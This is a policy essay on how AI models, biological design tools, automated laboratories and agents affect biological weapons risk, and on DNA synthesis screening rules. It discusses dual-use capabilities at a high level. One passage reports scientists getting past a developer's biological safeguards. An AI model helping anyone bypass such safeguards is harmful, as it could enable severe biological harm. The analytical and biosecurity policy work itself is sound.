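OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It had rated its o3 model lower, at "medium", according to Chaudhry. OpenAI can give a "High" rating without having measured uplift. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI explained that it had given an earlier product the rating as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the product had crossed the threshold, which it defined as meaningfully helping a novice cause severe biological harm.

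Independent testers at SecureBio found Astra highly capable, but their *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biology. The system card also includes a test closer to laboratory work, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. It measured how much of a laboratory workflow Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. The workflow was simulated, so this test also leaves out the physical work.

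### Evidence that arrives late

Several delays add up to the three-year lag between models and policy that the roundtable participant described. A company releases a model months after training it. Researchers then have to recruit people, run the study and publish it, and officials take longer still to absorb the result. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 and published its trial in January 2024, and Stephenson cited the trial in June 2025.

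Hong and colleagues published faster, six months after their last session. Even so, companies released two new models while the trial was running, and by November 2026 its results applied to AI from more than a year earlier. Other kinds of testing can be quicker. SecureBio got access to Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. It relied largely on benchmarks, though. An eight-week laboratory trial would not have fit in that time, and the fastest methods usually resemble real work the least.

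A language model's score on a knowledge test can be out of date within months, but findings about how people learn to handle cells should last longer, because manual skills and lab equipment change more slowly than software.

Peppin and co-authors raised a different objection in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Stephenson quotes their description of existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and transparency. The criticism fits the small planning studies of 2024, but it is less fair to Hong and colleagues, who registered their main measure in advance and kept the people assessing the samples from knowing who had used an LLM. Developers' ratings have improved less in methods and transparency, as Mowshowitz's complaint about the missing threshold shows.

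Hendrycks and Hiscott respond to demands for proof of the threat by arguing that safeguards take months to build, so waiting for proof means starting too late. Lim's team makes a milder version of the point in *Converging Risks*, writing that waiting for definitive evidence "may itself carry risks". This is a good argument for acting early, especially on measures that are cheap or easy to reverse. It doesn't address what Peppin and co-authors say the studies show, and governments still need estimates of uplift to decide how strict to be.

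### Where this leaves Lim's middle position

The two novice studies fit the claim by Lim's team that AI lowers informational barriers while experimental constraints remain significant. AI helped beginners a great deal with written and computer-based problems, but more than nine in ten still failed to complete the core laboratory tasks. The studies also support a call that Lim makes alone, in the roundtable paper, for sustained AI safety assessments, because the models tested in even a careful trial are soon out of date.

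Lim's use of the VCT is weaker. The phrase "aspects of expertise" is accurate, but in the roundtable paper Lim doesn't mention that the test doesn't involve a person using the model. A policymaker who read only that page could easily have concluded that anyone with a chatbot now had a virologist's skills.

The laboratory trial also raises a harder problem for the middle position, which treats tacit knowledge as one of the main remaining barriers. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners managed it without a mentor or an LLM. In the DNA task, much of the trouble came from bad information, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialized systems make fewer such errors. As Brent and McKelvey would expect, some of the difficulty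 that looks like a lack of skill may therefore be a lack of accurate information, which better models can provide.

In May 2026 Lim's team implied that widely available AI had not yet "substantially" lowered barriers to harmful biological work. Four months later, in its CB-1 judgment, Anthropic judged that one of its models could "meaningfully" help a person with basic training, though it restricts access to that version. The two statements are compatible only if meaningful help can fall short of a substantial change, and neither Lim's team nor Anthropic has quantified the difference. The most direct way to do so would be to repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with late-2026 models and enough participants to detect a doubling.

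## Biological design tools, automated laboratories and safeguards

Experts already know most of what an LLM tells a beginner, but a biological design tool can give them an answer that nobody had before, such as the likely shape of a protein that no laboratory has studied. The novice trials therefore provide little evidence about design tools.

### How a design tool differs from a chatbot

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink introduced the term "biological design tool" and argued that LLMs would mainly lower barriers to misuse, while design tools would mainly increase the maximum possible harm. Roundtable participants drew much the same distinction two years later. Lim's paper lists AlphaFold and LLMs side by side as signs of rapid progress in AI, without drawing this distinction.

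AlphaFold shows why the distinction matters. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, says AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 experimentally determined protein structures. In the roundtable report, Chaudhry notes that an open database now holds AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Anyone can look one up, but a beginner would have little idea what to do with it. Other tools work in the opposite direction and propose new proteins for a chosen purpose, which makes them design tools in a narrower sense.

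Biologists work in a cycle of designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result, so a design is only a hypothesis until it has been tested. The National Academies found that AI helps most with ideas and design, and can also help people learn from the data, but doesn't necessarily make the physical work easier. Twenty months later, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on November 16, likewise says that someone has to make and evaluate an AI-generated design to find out whether it is useful.

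A little arithmetic shows who gains from better designs. If each design has the same chance of working, the average number a team must test to find one that works is:

average number of tests = 1 ÷ share of designs that work

Suppose that 1 in 100 designs for a harmless industrial enzyme works. A team will test 100 designs on average to find one that does. A better tool that raises the share to 1 in 10 cuts the average to 10, but the team still needs a laboratory and people who can run the tests, so a group without them gains almost nothing. If nearly every design worked the first time, testing would hardly matter, and Sandbrink accepts that design tools would then lower barriers too.

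Sandbrink also considered what happens when people have both kinds of AI:

| | Without LLMs | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can use existing capabilities |
| With design tools | Skilled people can do more than before | More people can use the new capabilities as well |

The bottom right cell is the most worrying, because an LLM could operate a design tool for someone who doesn't understand it. In 2023, Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative and asked for studies comparing AI with the internet. Researchers have since run such studies on LLMs, but the evidence on design tools is still mostly expert judgment about what the tools can do.

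### What the tools can do so far

The National Academies committee considered three harmful uses of biological design tools, in order of difficulty. It judged that existing tools could design simple harmful molecules such as toxins, though the resulting threat would probably be local. It found that tools might model a few specific features relevant to making an existing pathogen more dangerous, but that data were too scarce and the biology too complex for them to do much more. It found no tool that could design a virus from scratch, and no dataset suitable for training such a tool.

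That last finding dates from March 2025, and research soon moved beyond it. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked. They started from a well-studied natural virus, and most of their designs failed. Designing a virus that could cause a human epidemic is much harder, because the designer would have to predict how it would behave in people and spread between them. The committee had identified the relevant gaps in data and modeling.

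The committee had also recommended an "if-then" strategy for responding to this kind of news, in which officials decide in advance which developments should trigger a new assessment. One of its examples was a model that could "predictably" generate a new virus able to copy itself, which should prompt an assessment of the weapons risk. Most of the designs in the 2025 result failed, so it arguably falls short of "predictably", but it is close enough to justify the assessment. As part of the strategy, the committee also recommended watching for new datasets, which give officials an earlier warning than finished tools because a model can't learn a relationship that nobody has measured.

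RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the Global Risk Index in 2025. It covers 57 individual tools, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The assessors rated 13 of them (23%) "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 (26%) "Amber", meaning that they need a closer look case by case. The share of tools that raise concern is probably lower among all biological AI tools, because the assessors chose state-of-the-art ones.

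The index rates what a tool could contribute to misuse, so a Red rating does not measure uplift. Uplift would be hard to measure because the people most likely to benefit are trained scientists, who are few and expensive to recruit. RAND describes existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive" and is building an observatory that will rate new tools as they appear.

### Whether automation replaces skill

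If building and testing are what hold people back, automated laboratories could matter more than better designs. Lim names two kinds in the roundtable paper, cloud laboratories and biofoundries. The paper describes cloud laboratories as largely automated and as letting scientists run entire experiments remotely "to a certain extent". It contains no claim that this removes the need for skill.

Chaudhry warns that AI and automated laboratories could make both advanced skills and physical access to a lab unnecessary. The National Academies also said in 2025 that better automation might ease the building and testing stages in the future.

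Whether Chaudhry is right depends on the kind of skill. Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge into three types. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for handling a pipette. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could explain but rarely write down. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. Robots could replace much of the first type, while an AI assistant might supply much of the other two. Brent and McKelvey argue that models can put know-how into words, but this applies mainly to the weak type. Automation would cover the somatic knowledge that their argument leaves out.

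But automation also requires skill. A person at the bench corrects small problems without thinking about them, whereas someone using a machine has to specify each step and anticipate what could go wrong. Someone also has to notice when the machine has run without errors but produced meaningless results. These tasks require less dexterity and more planning, and an experienced biologist will find them easier than a beginner will. Neither Chaudhry nor Sandbrink cites a trial in which beginners used an automated laboratory, so it is unclear how much skill automation saves them. Hong and colleagues' design would be well suited to testing this, with a cloud laboratory in place of the bench.

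Renting a laboratory also means dealing with a company, which can check its customers and keep records. Chaudhry says that some cloud laboratories, but not all, screen requests for dangerous experiments. Automation could therefore replace the need for skill with a barrier that depends on how careful the company is.

### AI agents

AI agents may take over some of the planning that automation requires. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes agents as models that combine reasoning with planning, memory and the use of other software, and can carry out complex workflows on their own. The brief focuses on agents that use tools for biological design, engineering and experimental planning, and mostly leaves aside tools for defense or quality control. It calls its account of the risks preliminary.

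Agents bring Sandbrink's two categories together, since an LLM can choose a design tool, run it and interpret the output. Evaluating either one alone could miss what they can do together. Participants at the 2025 roundtable had already warned that capability often emerges when people chain several tools together.

Agents could also weaken one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main arguments, that weapons programs struggle because large teams can't cooperate well in secret. Sandbrink suggested that AI that can do scientific work on its own might let an individual or a small group do what once took a large team. The 2026 evidence only partly supports this, because Astra's laboratory workflow was simulated and teams using Anthropic's newest model still produced infeasible plans. Agents have clearly become useful for the computer-based part of biology, but their effect on the physical part is still mostly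 a prediction.

### Options for evaluation, access and government

The Federation of American Scientists drew five policy options from the roundtable: fast evaluation of uplift, a longer research program, stronger DNA synthesis screening, tiered access to AI models, and clearer federal responsibility. Lim's call for sustained AI safety assessments overlaps with the first two, but their paper doesn't mention screening.

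For evaluation, the Federation suggests that the US government run a permanent program of quick, repeated tests involving both biologists and AI specialists. It also suggests that Congress separately fund research that includes cheaper benchmarks and real-world studies. Both are needed because the slower real-world studies can show which quick tests predict what people manage to do in the laboratory.

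Tiered access, which the Federation calls "managed access", means developers give more sensitive capabilities only to users they have checked, and monitor their use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* outlines a version for biological AI tools that combines risk levels, tiers of access and ways to verify that users are legitimate. Tiered access is practical for a model that runs on a company's own servers, but much harder for design tools because academic and commercial developers often release them openly, as Sandbrink observed. Stephenson points out in the roundtable report that a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing it.

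Checking users is also difficult. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had used its models in ways that got past its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm. The case shows that the safeguards were imperfect and that a credentialed scientist can also show a suspicious pattern of use. Sandbrink warns that strict controls could entrench inequality by giving only some people access to powerful tools.

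The option on federal responsibility addresses confusion over which agency should be in charge. Chaudhry illustrates the problem by asking whether the government should treat an AI that can design DNA as a munition, a software product or a public health issue, since each answer points to a different agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the US system is "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat. The rules do leave a gap around design tools. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous experiments that begin with a computer design, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it generally doesn't prohibit the computational work itself. This limit is defensible, since most such work is beneficial and a design does no harm until someone makes it, but it relies heavily on controls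 at the point where designs become physical.

### DNA synthesis screening

Screening is the main control at that point. Its great advantage is that governments can adopt it without first settling the argument about AI. If AI is a mirage, screening still guards against people who never use it. If AI is a normal technology that gradually gives more people biological knowledge, many of them will still need to order DNA. Even an AI system with goals of its own would need physical material to create a biological threat. Screening is also useful whichever side is right about laboratory skill. It makes up for some of the lost protection if Brent and McKelvey are right, and is a fairly cheap second barrier if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is.

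Screening has limits, because it may not recognize an unfamiliar harmful sequence and it works only where companies carry it out.

Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice in the United States. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private organizations developed screening software for DNA companies in the mid-2000s. The government issued a framework in 2024 that tied screening to federal research money, and on November 5, 2026, the White House replaced that framework with a stricter national policy.

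The new policy requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the suppliers and their software, whereas the old framework relied on companies to vouch for themselves. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

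This policy does much of what the Federation had proposed in January, including better customer checks and clearer reporting. But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to comply, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Those buyers include the amateurs outside institutions whom Lim studied, the group that most worries people who fear falling barriers. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on available funding.

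Only Congress can close the gap permanently, and support for a law is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June that calls for mandatory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American DNA companies. The companies have commercial reasons as well as public-spirited ones. DNA makers that already screen would no longer lose business to competitors that don't, and the legal duty would fall on an industry other than AI. These commercial motives don't make the proposal worse, but screening shouldn't become a reason to ask less of AI developers.

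Several bills are before Congress. One from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Others focus on technical standards or federal purchasing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, the Senate's S. 3741 and the House's H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

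Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that a US law could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, without waiting for a treaty, to keep access to the American market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have initiatives of their own. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for legitimate scientists to buy.
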